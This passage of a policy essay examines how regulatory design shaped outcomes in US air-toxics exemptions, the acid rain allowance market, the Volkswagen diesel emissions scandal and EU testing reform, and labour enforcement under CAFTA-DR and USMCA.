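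There is less evidence on how the rules affected air pollution. *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* examined five of the most expensive rules from 1995 to 2000. It found important reductions in emissions at printing works and at pulp and paper mills between the rules' publication and their compliance dates, although the mills cut less than EPA had expected. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, which covers the same round of rules, explains that few such studies exist because detailed emissions data are scarce. It seems fair to conclude that the 1990 design produced rules and some reductions in emissions, but that firms had far more influence than the public over the details of the rules.

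### Exemptions by email

The amendments left the president with one broad discretionary power. Under section 112(i)(4), he may exempt a plant from a toxics limit for up to two years if the technology to meet it is "not available" and the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. No president used this power before 2025.

That March, the Trump administration invited companies to apply for exemptions by email. ProPublica's *Trump exempted some of the biggest polluters from air quality rules* (2026) draws on at least 3,000 pages of the resulting correspondence, obtained through public records requests. One application came from a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. Its manager wrote that low compliance costs mattered for national security, and the plant received an exemption eleven days later. The White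 House didn't consult EPA's scientists on the requests it granted, and it appears to have refused few. More than 70 of the exempted facilities had faced formal EPA enforcement in the previous five years.

The first proclamation, in April 2025, exempted 68 coal plants in 23 states, according to *Trump Gave OK for 68 Coal Plants to Ignore Clean Air Act* by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation that has sued over the exemptions. Later proclamations exempted chemical works, refineries, medical sterilisers and coke ovens, and the administration added more petrochemical plants in July 2026. By October 2026 the total had reached 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to Lipton and Joselow's *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (2026).

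The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, told its members that coal plants exempted in the July 2025 round must still meet the limits that applied before EPA tightened them in 2024. Their deadline for the tighter limits moves from July 2027 to July 2029, and the president can renew the exemption. The public therefore goes without the latest improvement for at least two more years and can't be sure when it will arrive.

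The administration's stated reason, that the technology to comply was unavailable, is open to question. For eleven coke plants, the proclamation said the technology "does not exist in a commercially viable form" that would let them comply in time, as quoted in a complaint filed by Earthjustice (2025). *Trump Proclamation Exempts Nation's Dirtiest Coal Plants from Mercury & Air Toxics*, by the environmental group NRDC, reports from EPA data that the exempted coal plants already emitted an average of 0.007 pounds of fine particles per million British thermal units of fuel, below the new limit of 0.010. An average can hide plants that were well above the limit, and the 2024 rule contained other requirements, but it's hard to see how the technology could have been unavailable to all of them. Some exemptions may therefore have changed little in practice, at least for particles.

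Environmental groups have challenged several of the proclamations. Ten organisations sued over the one that gave 50 chemical plants and refineries two more years (E&E News, *Greens challenge EPA air pollution passes*). In August 2026, a former Justice Department lawyer who had once defended EPA's rules in court was challenging the rollbacks (Buckley 2026, *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*).

Whether this counts as regulatory capture depends on who started it. Lipton and Joselow report that before 2025 the chemical industry had pleaded with officials, filed lawsuits and appealed to Congress, but officials and courts had largely rejected its arguments. Then a new administration with its own deregulatory aims offered relief that firms could get by sending an email. *The Political Economy of Environmental Regulation* traces the background to the 1990s, when support for environmental law began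 to divide along party lines. Partisan change is therefore a better explanation than a slow capture of EPA, though the firms' concentrated stakes still mattered. Within two weeks of the offer, executives across several industries had begun sending requests, while the neighbours of their plants had no equivalent address to write to.

### How the acid rain programme works

The sulphur dioxide that caused acid rain came largely from old coal-fired power stations, which earlier versions of the Clean Air Act had helped keep running. In 1970 and 1977 Congress set strict limits for new plants but exempted existing ones (Huber 2011, *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*). Legislators expected the old plants to retire soon, but many owners kept them running longer because a replacement would have needed expensive controls. One study Huber cites found that such exemptions raised pollution by 27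 per cent compared with states that didn't grant them. Another found that regulation made the stock of plants older but still reduced total emissions.

The 1990 programme regulated the old plants by limiting their combined emissions. Congress aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level, with a final cap of 8.95 million tons for power stations. The government issues a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. It gives most of them free to existing plants, based on how much fuel each plant burned in the past. At the end of the year, each plant must surrender an allowance for every ton it emitted, and it may sell or save any left over.

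Suppose two plants each emit 30,000 tons and receive 20,000 allowances. The first can cut its emissions for $150 a ton and the second for $500. If each cuts 10,000 tons, they spend a total of $6.5 million. If the first instead cuts 20,000 tons and sells its 10,000 spare allowances to the second for $300 each, the cuts cost $3 million. The first plant's sales cover its costs, and the second pays $3 million rather than $5 million. The two plants emit a total of 40,000 tons in either case.

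Trading is safe only if someone counts the tons accurately. The law requires plants to run continuous emissions monitors in their chimneys and report hourly figures, which EPA checks and publishes. If a monitor fails, the operator has to fill the gap with an estimate, which becomes less favourable to the plant as the gaps grow. Owners therefore lose money when their monitors don't work, whereas under a conventional rule a broken monitor can protect a polluter by leaving inspectors without evidence of a violation.

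The penalty is also automatic. For each ton emitted without an allowance, the owner owes $2,000 in 1990 dollars and must give up an allowance from the following year. The amount rises with inflation, so it doesn't lose value as a fixed fine would. The payment is due without any demand from EPA, which doesn't have to prove harm, negotiate a settlement or persuade a prosecutor to take the case. If the second plant in the example had ignored its 10,000 excess tons, it would have owed $20 million at the original rate, compared with $3 million to buy the allowances.

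Congress also limited how many plants EPA had to deal with at first. The programme began in 1995 with 110 of the highest-emitting power stations, mostly in the Midwest and the East, and expanded in 2000 to almost all sizeable fossil-fuel plants. The statute named the first 110 and set out how many allowances each would get, which left lobbyists much less to change during rule-writing. They had bargained before enactment, some of them successfully. Plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared an extra 200,000 allowances a year in the first phase, and a special reserve rewarded utilities that installed scrubbers. These concessions were visible in the statute, and most drew on allowances that Congress had already counted.

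In 1995 the participating plants emitted 5.3 million tons of sulphur dioxide, about 39 per cent less than the 8.7 million their allowances permitted. EPA reported that all of them complied, including units that had joined the first phase early. Compliance stayed nearly complete in later years. Power stations' emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 11.9 million in 1995, 10.2 million in 2005 and about 5.1 million in 2010. They dropped below the final cap in 2007, three years before it took full effect.

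The free allowances also gave companies a reason to defend the programme. Plants saved about 3.4 million of them from 1995 alone, worth roughly $340 million at $100 each, and repeal would have made them worthless. Patashnik thinks this kind of stake helps a reform last.

### Cheap coal and the end of the market

The design only partly explains these results. Congress had loosened federal control of railways in 1980, and freight rates then fell, making low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana cheap enough to burn in the Midwest. Some plants had begun switching before the programme started because the coal was better value. In their 2013 history of the allowance market, the economists Schmalensee and Stavins treat the railway reform as a major reason why the cuts cost so much less than expected.

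Some of the fall in emissions would have happened without the law, so comparing 1990 with 1995 exaggerates the programme's effect. The perfect compliance record is also weaker evidence that the programme was strong if complying was cheap. Allowances cost between about $70 and $200 for most of the 1990s, well below most forecasts, so utilities had little reason to risk a $2,000 penalty or spend heavily on changing the law. Nobody can say whether the programme would have held up as well if allowances had cost $1,000 from the start.

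Cheap coal doesn't explain everything. Utilities also installed scrubbers at more than twenty generating units in the first phase, which would have earned them nothing without a limit on sulphur or a reward for removing it. The law's design also let plants take advantage of the coal. In 1990 Congress set the number of tons and left the method to the owners, so they could use a cheap solution that few legislators had foreseen. The 1977 law's scrubber requirement would have made much of the saving impossible, because a plant would have had to clean its exhaust whatever it burned.

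Later government decisions destroyed the market. Researchers had learned that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide killed people far from the power stations, so in 2005 EPA issued a stricter rule for eastern states. From 2010 it would have required plants there to surrender two allowances for each ton. Utilities rushed to buy allowances to save for later, and the price rose above $1,500 before falling back. In 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, partly because EPA had no authority to change the value of allowances that Congress had created. The court later let the rule stay in force until EPA replaced it. The replacement, issued in 2011, set separate limits for each state and created new allowances. Plants could no longer use the old allowances to meet the limits that constrained them. At EPA's auction in 2012, an old allowance sold for less than a dollar.

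Sulphur emissions kept falling after the allowance market collapsed, because of the newer rules, the shift from coal to gas, and plants' preparations for the 2012 toxics limits, which also required cuts in acidic gases. The market lost its value partly because regulators wanted deeper cuts than the 1990 law allowed, unlike the usual case in which industry weakens a rule. But the collapse shows the risk of relying on firms' investments to protect a policy. The change in the rules wiped out most of the value of the allowances companies had saved, and those companies might reasonably be slower to invest in the next market.

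### Missed air-quality deadlines

The Clean Air Act also sets national standards for outdoor air, whatever the source of the pollution, and leaves states to plan how to meet them. The record on these standards is much worse than on acid rain. Congress or EPA has extended the original 1975 deadline many times. In March 2022, fifteen counties with nearly 21 million people still failed a standard for fine particles that EPA set in 2012, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Counties in 37 states, districts and territories failed the standard for some other pollutant. The legal scholar Richard Revesz calls this continuing failure to meet the standards "institutionalized nonattainment".

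The essay also reports that, by 2005, only 37 of 338 goals (about 11 per cent) in the 1990 amendments had been met on time, citing the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The audit counted actions that EPA had to take, such as issuing rules, rather than places with clean air. It also found that EPA had finished most of these actions, though many were late. The record of section 112 before 1990 suggests that a deadline an agency misses by three years still achieves more than having no deadline.

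Ordinary voters caused some of the delay in cleaning up city air. To meet the 1970 standards, EPA proposed parking surcharges and cuts in the number of spaces. Drivers were furious, and in 1974 Congress barred the agency from spending money to regulate parking. That year Congress also banned a device that kept new cars from starting until the occupants fastened their seatbelts, again after motorists protested. Both measures would have imposed expense or inconvenience on millions of people, so neither is a case of a few firms defeating the public. In Wilson's terms, the politics of city air is often majoritarian, even though the same statute imposes concentrated costs elsewhere.

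According to the Cato essay, members of Congress win credit for setting an ambitious goal, and again for rescuing constituents from the agency that tries to reach it. Making the goal realistic would require them to cooperate for little personal reward, so they leave it in place and restrict the agency's budget. This general explanation fits the parking case well but acid rain less well. Congress set an ambitious goal for acid rain and an agency met it, apparently because Congress had also settled who would pay and how.

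Industry has resisted the air-quality standards too. According to *The Political Economy of Environmental Regulation*, EPA relaxed its ozone limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million in the late 1970s under threat of industry lawsuits, and environmentalists had to sue before it tightened the limit to 0.08 in 1997. The 1997 change was only the second revision of the ozone and particle standards since 1971, although the act calls for a review every five years.

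In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Twenty-five Republican-led states and many business groups sued, and under President Trump EPA stopped defending the rule and asked the court to cancel it. Three judges unanimously refused in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026). The standard survived, but states and counties still have years to meet it.

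## European diesel cars: limits met in the test and exceeded on the road

Until 2017, European regulators judged a diesel car mainly by its exhaust during a laboratory test of about twenty minutes, before the model went on sale. Most models passed but then emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Power stations in the American acid rain programme, by contrast, report their hourly sulphur dioxide emissions.

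Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form ozone. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, contributed to about 72,000 premature deaths in the EU in 2012, according to an official estimate cited in the findings of a European Parliament investigation, *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017). The estimate covers every source of the gas, including power stations and boilers. Pedestrians and car owners could not tell when a car emitted too much. The few large manufacturers that would have to pay for cleaner exhaust knew far more about their cars' emissions than anyone else.

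The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) set the limits. Its Euro 5 standard, which took effect in 2009, allowed diesel cars to emit 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Euro 6, which applied to new models from 2014, lowered the limit to 80 milligrams. The regulation also required manufacturers to build cars that would comply "in normal use".

### Approval by laboratory test

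To sell a model in the EU, a manufacturer needed *type approval*, a certificate that the design met the rules. It could apply to any of the 28 national authorities, and an approval from one was valid throughout the EU. Manufacturers often chose the authority in their home country, but they could also compare authorities on fees, speed and how flexibly they interpreted the rules. Authorities hardly ever refused an application, because manufacturers stopped the process when they expected a refusal. Only the authority that had approved a model could effectively withdraw the approval.

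A "technical service" was responsible for the test. The authority designated these testing bodies, but the manufacturer usually chose which one to use. The technical service's staff often just watched while the manufacturer ran the test in its own laboratory. Gieseke and Gerbrandy, citing evidence from the French technical service UTAC, report that extra tests would have cost technical services money and might have damaged their relations with manufacturers. The authorities and technical services denied that manufacturers' payments compromised them, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. American manufacturers also pay for certification, but their fees go to the Treasury, and Congress decides how much EPA gets.

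There was little checking after approval. Authorities relied mainly on the manufacturers' paperwork, or on repeats of the same test in the manufacturers' laboratories. Some countries had never tested a car already in use, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) borrows cars from private owners to check whether they still meet emissions limits.

The test, the New European Driving Cycle, was last updated in 1997. The car started cold, at between 20 and 30°C, and followed a fixed pattern of mostly slow and gentle driving. Because every test was the same, manufacturers could design cars to pass it. Some cars reduced their emission controls when the air was colder than 17°C, as it is for most of the year in northern Europe. Others did so about twenty minutes after the engine started, by which time the test would have ended.

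A *defeat device* is any part of a car's design, including its software, that senses driving conditions and makes the emission controls less effective in circumstances that drivers normally meet. The regulation banned such devices except when they were needed to protect the engine from damage and keep the car safe, when they worked only while the engine was starting, or when the official tests substantially covered the conditions in which they operated. After the scandal broke, every manufacturer that answered the inquiry's questions said it had relied on these exceptions.

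Reducing the controls saved money by cutting fuel consumption, letting drivers go longer between refills of the fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides, or allowing cheaper parts, depending on the system. The inquiry concluded that manufacturers could have met both limits on the road with the technology available when each one took effect. The better evidence for this is that some Euro 6 cars met the limit in independent road tests. The inquiry also argued that European companies already sold diesels in the United States, where the limit was only 44 milligrams, but this is less convincing because Volkswagen's American diesels cheated.

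### What officials knew

The Commission had signs of the problem by 2004 or 2005, while it was preparing the regulation. Legislators kept the old test anyway, because a new one would have delayed limits on diesel soot, which causes cancer. As a compromise, they required the Commission to review the test and adapt it if it no longer reflected emissions on the road. The choice was defensible in 2007, but it left officials to finish an important part of the law later.

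The Commission's own Joint Research Centre began measuring cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment in 2007 and published the results in early 2011. On average, the diesels emitted two to four times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and up to fourteen times the limit on some stretches. The ICCT, a non-profit research group, the Dutch research institute TNO and the German motoring club ADAC found similar gaps. Emissions on the road had stayed roughly constant for about fifteen years while the limits fell, so the gap had widened. A car that emitted 500 milligrams per kilometre, for example, would have emitted 2.8 times the Euro 5 limit and 6.3 times the Euro 6 limit.

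In 2011 the Commission set up a working group to design an on-road test, which it hoped to have in force when Euro 6 began in 2014. In 2012 it decided that manufacturers needed up to three more years to redesign their cars. Denmark's environment minister called the timetable "unacceptable" in January 2013, because her country couldn't meet its own air-quality targets with such cars on the road. The Commission's environment department also complained about the delays, but the industry department was in charge of vehicle standards. In March 2015, Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary denied the first part of the new test the majority it needed, so the vote was postponed until May.

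Officials also failed to investigate a more specific warning. In April 2012 the research centre told colleagues in the industry department about a diesel car that met its limit only when the air was between 20 and 30°C. One official replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the manufacturer had designed the car to pass the test. The department's two most senior officials later said nobody had told them. The research centre discussed the possible use of defeat devices in a 2013 report, but no national authority looked for one before September 2015.

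The working group was open to anyone, but most of those who came were from the industry. At three meetings in 2016, between 43 and 47 people attended, of whom 21 to 23 represented car manufacturers and 9 to 12 represented other automotive companies. Only one or two came from research institutes, civil society and campaign groups combined. The proportions resemble those Wagner and colleagues found in EPA's toxics rules, and the causes were probably similar. The Commission didn't have enough engineers of its own, and campaign groups couldn't afford to attend so many technical meetings. According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, industry representatives also delayed the work by reopening questions the group had settled.

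### How American regulators caught Volkswagen

According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the ICCT paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels in the United States: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. In May 2014 the researchers reported that the two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the American limit on the road.

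EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) began investigating that month. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university's findings with prompting the investigation. Volkswagen said it had found the cause, and in December it recalled nearly 500,000 cars. CARB tested repaired cars the following May and was still dissatisfied. The regulators wouldn't certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the results, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen's executives admitted to using a defeat device.

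The software detected a test from the car's speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

EPA had also missed the software for years. It tested only a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory, and neither those tests nor the manufacturers' checks on used cars had revealed a problem. Fire-alarm oversight worked here because an outside group had the money and equipment to measure a gas that drivers couldn't detect. European researchers had also measured it, so the two systems differed mainly in how regulators responded to the evidence.

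American regulators had two advantages. First, their rules required manufacturers to disclose every device that altered the emission controls, whether or not the manufacturer thought it was legal (DefTerre, 2016), so EPA could ask Volkswagen to justify what its cars were doing. The EU had a similar rule for lorries but didn't extend it to cars until 2016. Commission witnesses told the inquiry that they had thought defeat devices would be too expensive to develop for cars. Second, EPA could keep a model out of the whole national market, and Volkswagen couldn't apply to a different authority instead.

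### Penalties, recalls and compensation

In June and December 2016, Volkswagen agreed to two multi-billion-dollar settlements with the EPA, according to European Sources Online. The first provided up to $10 billion to buy back about 475,000 cars or compensate owners who had theirs repaired. That was up to about $21,000 a car, much of it the price of the car itself. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, more than $7,000 for each car it had sold in the United States with the software.

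Europe had many more of the cars, and Volkswagen said in October 2015 that it would recall 8.5 million of them. But when the European Parliament's inquiry reported in March 2017, no EU country had punished a manufacturer under the regulation or withdrawn an approval. The regulation required governments to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties and report them to the Commission by January 2009. Only Denmark, Ireland, Finland and Hungary had reported theirs by the end of that year.

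Volkswagen and the German approval authority argued that fines and compensation were unnecessary because the recall would make the cars legal. American regulators couldn't rely on a recall in the same way, because Volkswagen couldn't repair the equivalent cars well enough to meet the much stricter American limit. Some of the difference between what the company paid in Europe and in the United States therefore came from the limits rather than from how willing officials were to enforce them.

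German prosecutors eventually acted, and in 2018 Volkswagen accepted a fine of €1 billion over 10.7 million cars worldwide, or about €93 a car. Only €5 million of that was a penalty, and the rest took back profits. In 2021 the Commission used its cartel powers to fine Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

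Compensation for European owners depended mostly on private lawsuits. In 2020 more than 200,000 Germans accepted settlements from Volkswagen of €1,350 to €6,257 each, and Germany's highest civil court ruled that the company had deliberately deceived its customers. These payments went to people who had bought the cars and did not compensate others who had breathed the exhaust.

### Testing on the road

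The EU's on-road test applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. A driver takes the car onto ordinary roads with portable equipment that measures the exhaust. Because the route and traffic vary, software can't recognise the test as easily. Experts warned the inquiry, however, that a car might still detect the equipment, for instance because its boot was open.

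Governments weakened the limit when they adopted the on-road test. Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so the rules multiply the limit by a "conformity factor". The Commission estimated the average measurement error at 18.75 per cent, and the maximum was about 30 per cent. Those errors would justify a limit of 95 to 104 milligrams instead of 80. On 28 October 2015, forty days after the EPA announced the violations, national representatives chose a factor of 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams. They set a factor of 1.5, or 120 milligrams, for new models from 2020. The Commission had proposed lower factors, but eleven governments strongly opposed them.

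Few people who were angry about Volkswagen knew that a technical committee was meeting in Brussels to choose a multiplier. That explains the vote better than the usual account of a coalition that loses interest, since public attention had hardly faded by then. Manufacturers also had a reasonable case for some extra time, because they had to redesign cars that had only needed to pass in a laboratory. Even 168 milligrams was an improvement on having no enforceable limit on the road.

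Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over the factors and won in 2018, but the EU's Court of Justice reversed the ruling in 2022 because the cities lacked standing. The Commission lowered the factor anyway, to 1.43 and then to 1.1 for new models from September 2023. The limit that regulators had weakened in 2015 became almost as strict as the original, partly because better equipment had removed the technical excuse for a large allowance.

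A new type-approval regulation, which took effect in September 2020, also addressed the lack of checks after approval. Countries must test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules, or up to €300 million for 10,000 cars. Accredited independent laboratories can also run the official checks on used cars, so a group such as the ICCT no longer has to persuade regulators that its method is valid.

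Road measurements since 2017 suggest that the new test worked. ADAC found that the first diesels approved under it emitted roughly three-quarters less nitrogen oxide than earlier Euro 6 diesels. Cheaper clean technology may have contributed, but road emissions had hardly fallen when laboratory limits were tightened several times before, so the change of test probably made a significant difference. Millions of older diesels remained in use, and most of them would emit too much until their owners scrapped them.

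### Jobs, diesel taxes and unclear drafting

Governments may have needed little persuasion to protect their car industries. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Commission and the member states were anxious not to burden manufacturers, and several witnesses told the inquiry that there had been no political interference. The dispute over Fiat supports this explanation. Germany's authority alleged that some of the group's cars contained an illegal defeat device, but Italy's authority, which had approved the cars, disagreed. Only Italy could withdraw the approvals, so Germany could do little except start mediation. But countries with car factories weren't all equally lenient. The inquiry lists eleven governments as strongly opposing lower conformity factors, and Germany, the home of Volkswagen, isn't among them.

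This explanation is hard to separate from industry influence, because a manufacturer with 50,000 employees in a country can influence its government with little lobbying. Gieseke and Gerbrandy attribute the delays partly to lobbying and partly to political priorities. That seems fair, although their evidence wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, because it doesn't show how much of the delay the lobbying caused.

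Tax policy explains the number of diesels better than it explains how much each one polluted. It doesn't explain, for example, why a car that passed at 23°C failed at 10°C. Diesel fuel was generally cheaper than petrol, partly because most governments taxed it less. Climate policy also favoured diesel engines, which emit less carbon dioxide. By the time of the inquiry, diesels made up more than half of new cars in almost every EU country. This greatly increased the harm from weak testing, and it may have discouraged governments from acting strongly against cars they had encouraged millions of people to buy.

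The regulation was unclear in places. It never defined "normal use", and manufacturers and several governments told the inquiry that they had understood the laboratory test to be the only requirement. The Commission was supposed to write detailed rules for applying the exceptions to the ban on defeat devices, but hadn't done so. Before 2015, however, no manufacturer or government had asked what the ban meant, perhaps because the uncertainty suited them.

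Courts have since disagreed about the ban. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that cars whose emission controls worked fully only between 15 and 33°C had a defeat device, and that a manufacturer couldn't justify such a device as engine protection if it would operate for most of the year. On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London read the same definition of a defeat device much more narrowly, in a case covering about 1.6 million claims. According to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026), the judge, Sara Cockerill, held that to count as a defeat device, a device must have the intentional or impermissible purpose of making the emission controls work differently when it senses the test.

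She examined twenty sample vehicles from five manufacturers. She found no illegal device in those from Ford, Renault and Nissan, but upheld allegations about some from Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën. Under a broader definition, she would have found defeat devices in cars from all five manufacturers, according to Formosa Deportiva's report on the judgment, *Alta corte rechaza la mayoría de las reclamaciones de dieselgate* (2026). Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) notes that the court scheduled a separate trial on damages for October 2026 and that appeals are likely.

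If the English reading is right, many of the cars were lawful, and the failure lay more in the law's design than in its enforcement. Either way, the Commission had a duty to update the test. By 2010 it had evidence from its own scientists that the test was unrealistic, but cars didn't have to pass a different one until 2017.

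## Labour rules in trade agreements: Guatemala and Mexico

Many American trade agreements require the other country to protect workers' rights. This duty usually binds governments rather than companies, so one government has to press another to make an employer obey. The United States pursued a case against Guatemala under the Central American agreement, CAFTA-DR, for failing to enforce its labour laws, and lost after nine years. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) allows the United States to act against a single factory's exports about a month after workers complain.

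These rules only loosely fit the pattern of many beneficiaries and few targets. The workers are dispersed, and they can lose their jobs for organising. But a labour code covers thousands of employers, and exporters often resist it with the help of a government that wants their investment. American unions have money, lawyers and their own reason to care, because low wages abroad can draw work away from their members. Wilson's interest group politics, with organised groups on both sides, describes this at least as well as his entrepreneurial politics. But Guatemalan and Mexican workers can't vote in American elections, so they depend on allies who share only some of their interests.

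### Nine years on one complaint

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and six Guatemalan workers' organisations complained to the US Department of Labor that Guatemala wasn't enforcing its own labour laws. Unions could file a complaint, but only a government could take Guatemala to arbitration.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | Unions file their complaint |
| July 2010 | The United States requests consultations with Guatemala |
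| August 2011 | The United States requests an arbitration panel |
| November 2012 | The panel forms, and both governments ask it to pause |
| April 2013 | The governments sign a plan to improve enforcement |
| September 2014 | The United States revives the case |
| June 2015 | The panel holds its hearing |
| June 2017 | The panel issues its final report |

The governments caused most of the delay. The United States took 27 months to request consultations. CAFTA-DR allowed about a month for choosing the arbitrators, according to *United States Initiates CAFTA-DR Labor Law Arbitration Against Guatemala* (2011), but choosing them took almost sixteen. The two governments then suspended the case for most of the next two years. Their 2013 plan gave Guatemala six months to carry out 18 commitments, such as better inspections and faster penalties. The Office of the US Trade Representative reports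 in *Guatemala Submission Under CAFTA-DR* that Guatemala took important steps but left critical ones undone.

The pause had a reasonable purpose, since a plan that worked would have helped more people than a ruling. But the unions had no way to end it when the six months ran out. The panel was slow too. The agreement called for a first report within 120 days of the panel's formation, but the final report came two years after the hearing. Guatemala's chosen arbitrator resigned in the meantime.

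### Why the United States lost

The panel accepted much of the American account. In its final report, *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017), it found that Guatemala had failed to make employers at eight workplaces obey court orders to reinstate or compensate 74 workers they had illegally dismissed, mostly for union activity. Four of the employers were cargo-handling companies at one port, three were clothing factories and one was a rubber producer.

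Under CAFTA-DR, a government broke the agreement only if its failures to enforce its labour laws were "sustained or recurring" and affected trade between member countries. It could also defend a failure as a reasonable decision about how to use its resources.

The panel read the first condition as requiring a line of connected behaviour, with failures too similar to be random. It rejected Guatemala's argument that the failures had to be deliberate and assumed, for the sake of argument, that the eight together met the condition.

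The second condition was harder to meet. Guatemala argued that a change in prices or trade volumes had to be proved. The United States argued that any failure that cut an exporter's labour costs was enough. The arbitral panel chose a test between the two. The failure had to give some competitive advantage to an employer that traded with another member country. The panel thought Guatemala's test would often be impossible to meet, because employers hold the cost data and the panel had no power to demand it. The panel's test still required some evidence about each employer.

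A factory would rarely gain much from unpaid wages alone. Suppose it pays 1,000 workers $300 a month and illegally dismisses ten of them. Nine months of back pay for those ten would come to $27,000, or 0.75 per cent of its annual payroll. The factory gains more by frightening the other 990 workers out of forming a union, but that gain is much harder to measure.

The panel inferred that gain at one clothing factory, Avandia. In November 2006 the company dismissed all nine leaders of a new union as workers tried to start collective bargaining. A court ordered their reinstatement eight days later, but after nine months only two were back, in lesser jobs. The panel concluded that this must have stopped the workers from organising and so given Avandia an advantage.

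The panel declined to make the same inference about the other companies. The United States had proved only one unlawful dismissal at the second clothing factory. The third factory had reinstated its 15 workers within about three months and closed soon afterwards. The panel had no evidence that the rubber producer itself exported to a member country, or that the port companies had passed any savings on to exporters.

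The claim failed because the United States hadn't shown that the same enforcement failures both recurred and affected trade. Avandia's case affected trade, but it was a single case. The eight cases together might have counted as recurring, but the United States hadn't shown that they affected trade as a group. The panel accepted that widely known failures could encourage other employers to break the law, and that the combined effect could count, but it had no evidence that other employers knew about these failures.

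The panel also rejected a second claim, about labour inspections. Most of the allegations concerned events after August 2011, when the United States requested the panel, so the panel disregarded them. It found only one proven failure, in 2007, when officials took no action against a factory that had obstructed inspectors.

Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR faults panel for 'incorrectly' concluding Guatemala labor violations did not affect trade* reports that USTR disputed the ruling but couldn't appeal it. In People's World's *After nine years, arbitrators bounce AFL-CIO complaint on Guatemala labor conditions*, an AFL-CIO official said that such labour provisions "simply do not work". That goes a little too far, because the American case also had weaknesses. The United States cited United Nations and International Labour Organization reports of widespread failures in Guatemala, but didn't rest its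 claim on them. Three of its witness statements had almost identical key paragraphs. A better-prepared case might have won under the same provisions.

Even a win would have done little to the employers, because CAFTA-DR's main penalty was a fine on the government, capped at about $15 million a year and meant for labour projects in that country. Guatemala's labour code failed in implementation, since courts issued orders that nobody enforced. The trade agreement's weakness was mostly in its design, which required proof that workers and foreign governments could seldom get.

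### How unions got a stronger agreement

The unions' best chance to change the design came when Congress had to approve a new agreement. President Trump's government signed the USMCA in 2018, but Democrats won control of the House of Representatives that November. He needed their votes, and they held out for stronger enforcement. In December 2019 the three governments added the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, the AFL-CIO endorsed the result, and the House approved it by 385 to 41. CAFTA-DR had passed the House in 2005 by two votes, with very few Democrats in favour, so its supporters had much less reason to satisfy the unions.

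The Guatemala case had exposed the limits of CAFTA-DR's labour chapter, and that chapter significantly influenced the people who campaigned for the mechanism, according to Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026). Companies with North American supply chains badly wanted the USMCA to pass, which probably made them readier to accept the mechanism. Cezar, whose figures on post-vote lobbying appeared earlier, argues that international businesses had little influence over the design of the labour rules, so they tried to influence their implementation.

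In Yandle's terms, American unions were partly bootleggers. They wanted Mexican workers to have real unions and Mexican labour to cost more. Their own interest gave them a reason to keep using the mechanism after the vote, which a purely charitable coalition might have lacked.

For decades, Mexican unions loyal to employers or the state had signed contracts designed to keep workers quiet. Independent unions had long campaigned against this system, and in 2019 Mexico passed a law that gave workers secret ballots on their union contracts and set up new labour courts. The American mechanism therefore supported a reform that already had defenders in Mexico.

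### From petition to remedy

Anyone can send a petition about a Mexican workplace to a committee led by USTR and the US Department of Labor. The committee has 30 days to decide whether the mechanism covers the plant and whether there is credible evidence that workers have lost their right to organise or bargain collectively. Nobody has to prove a national pattern or a competitive advantage. The mechanism generally covers plants that export or compete with traded goods, but excludes agriculture.

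If the evidence is good enough, USTR asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has ten days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish. If it finds a violation, the governments have ten days to work out a remedy. On this timetable, they should have a plan, or be ready for a panel, within about three months of the petition.

As soon as it makes the request, USTR can put pressure on the plant by telling the Treasury to suspend "liquidation", in which customs officials settle the final duty on imported goods. The plant's goods can still enter, as IANS explains in *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights*, but the importer no longer knows what they will cost. If a panel finds a violation, the United States can withdraw the plant's low tariffs or impose penalties on its goods. After repeated violations, it can refuse the goods entry. The employer bears these penalties, whereas Guatemalan taxpayers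 would have paid a CAFTA-DR fine.

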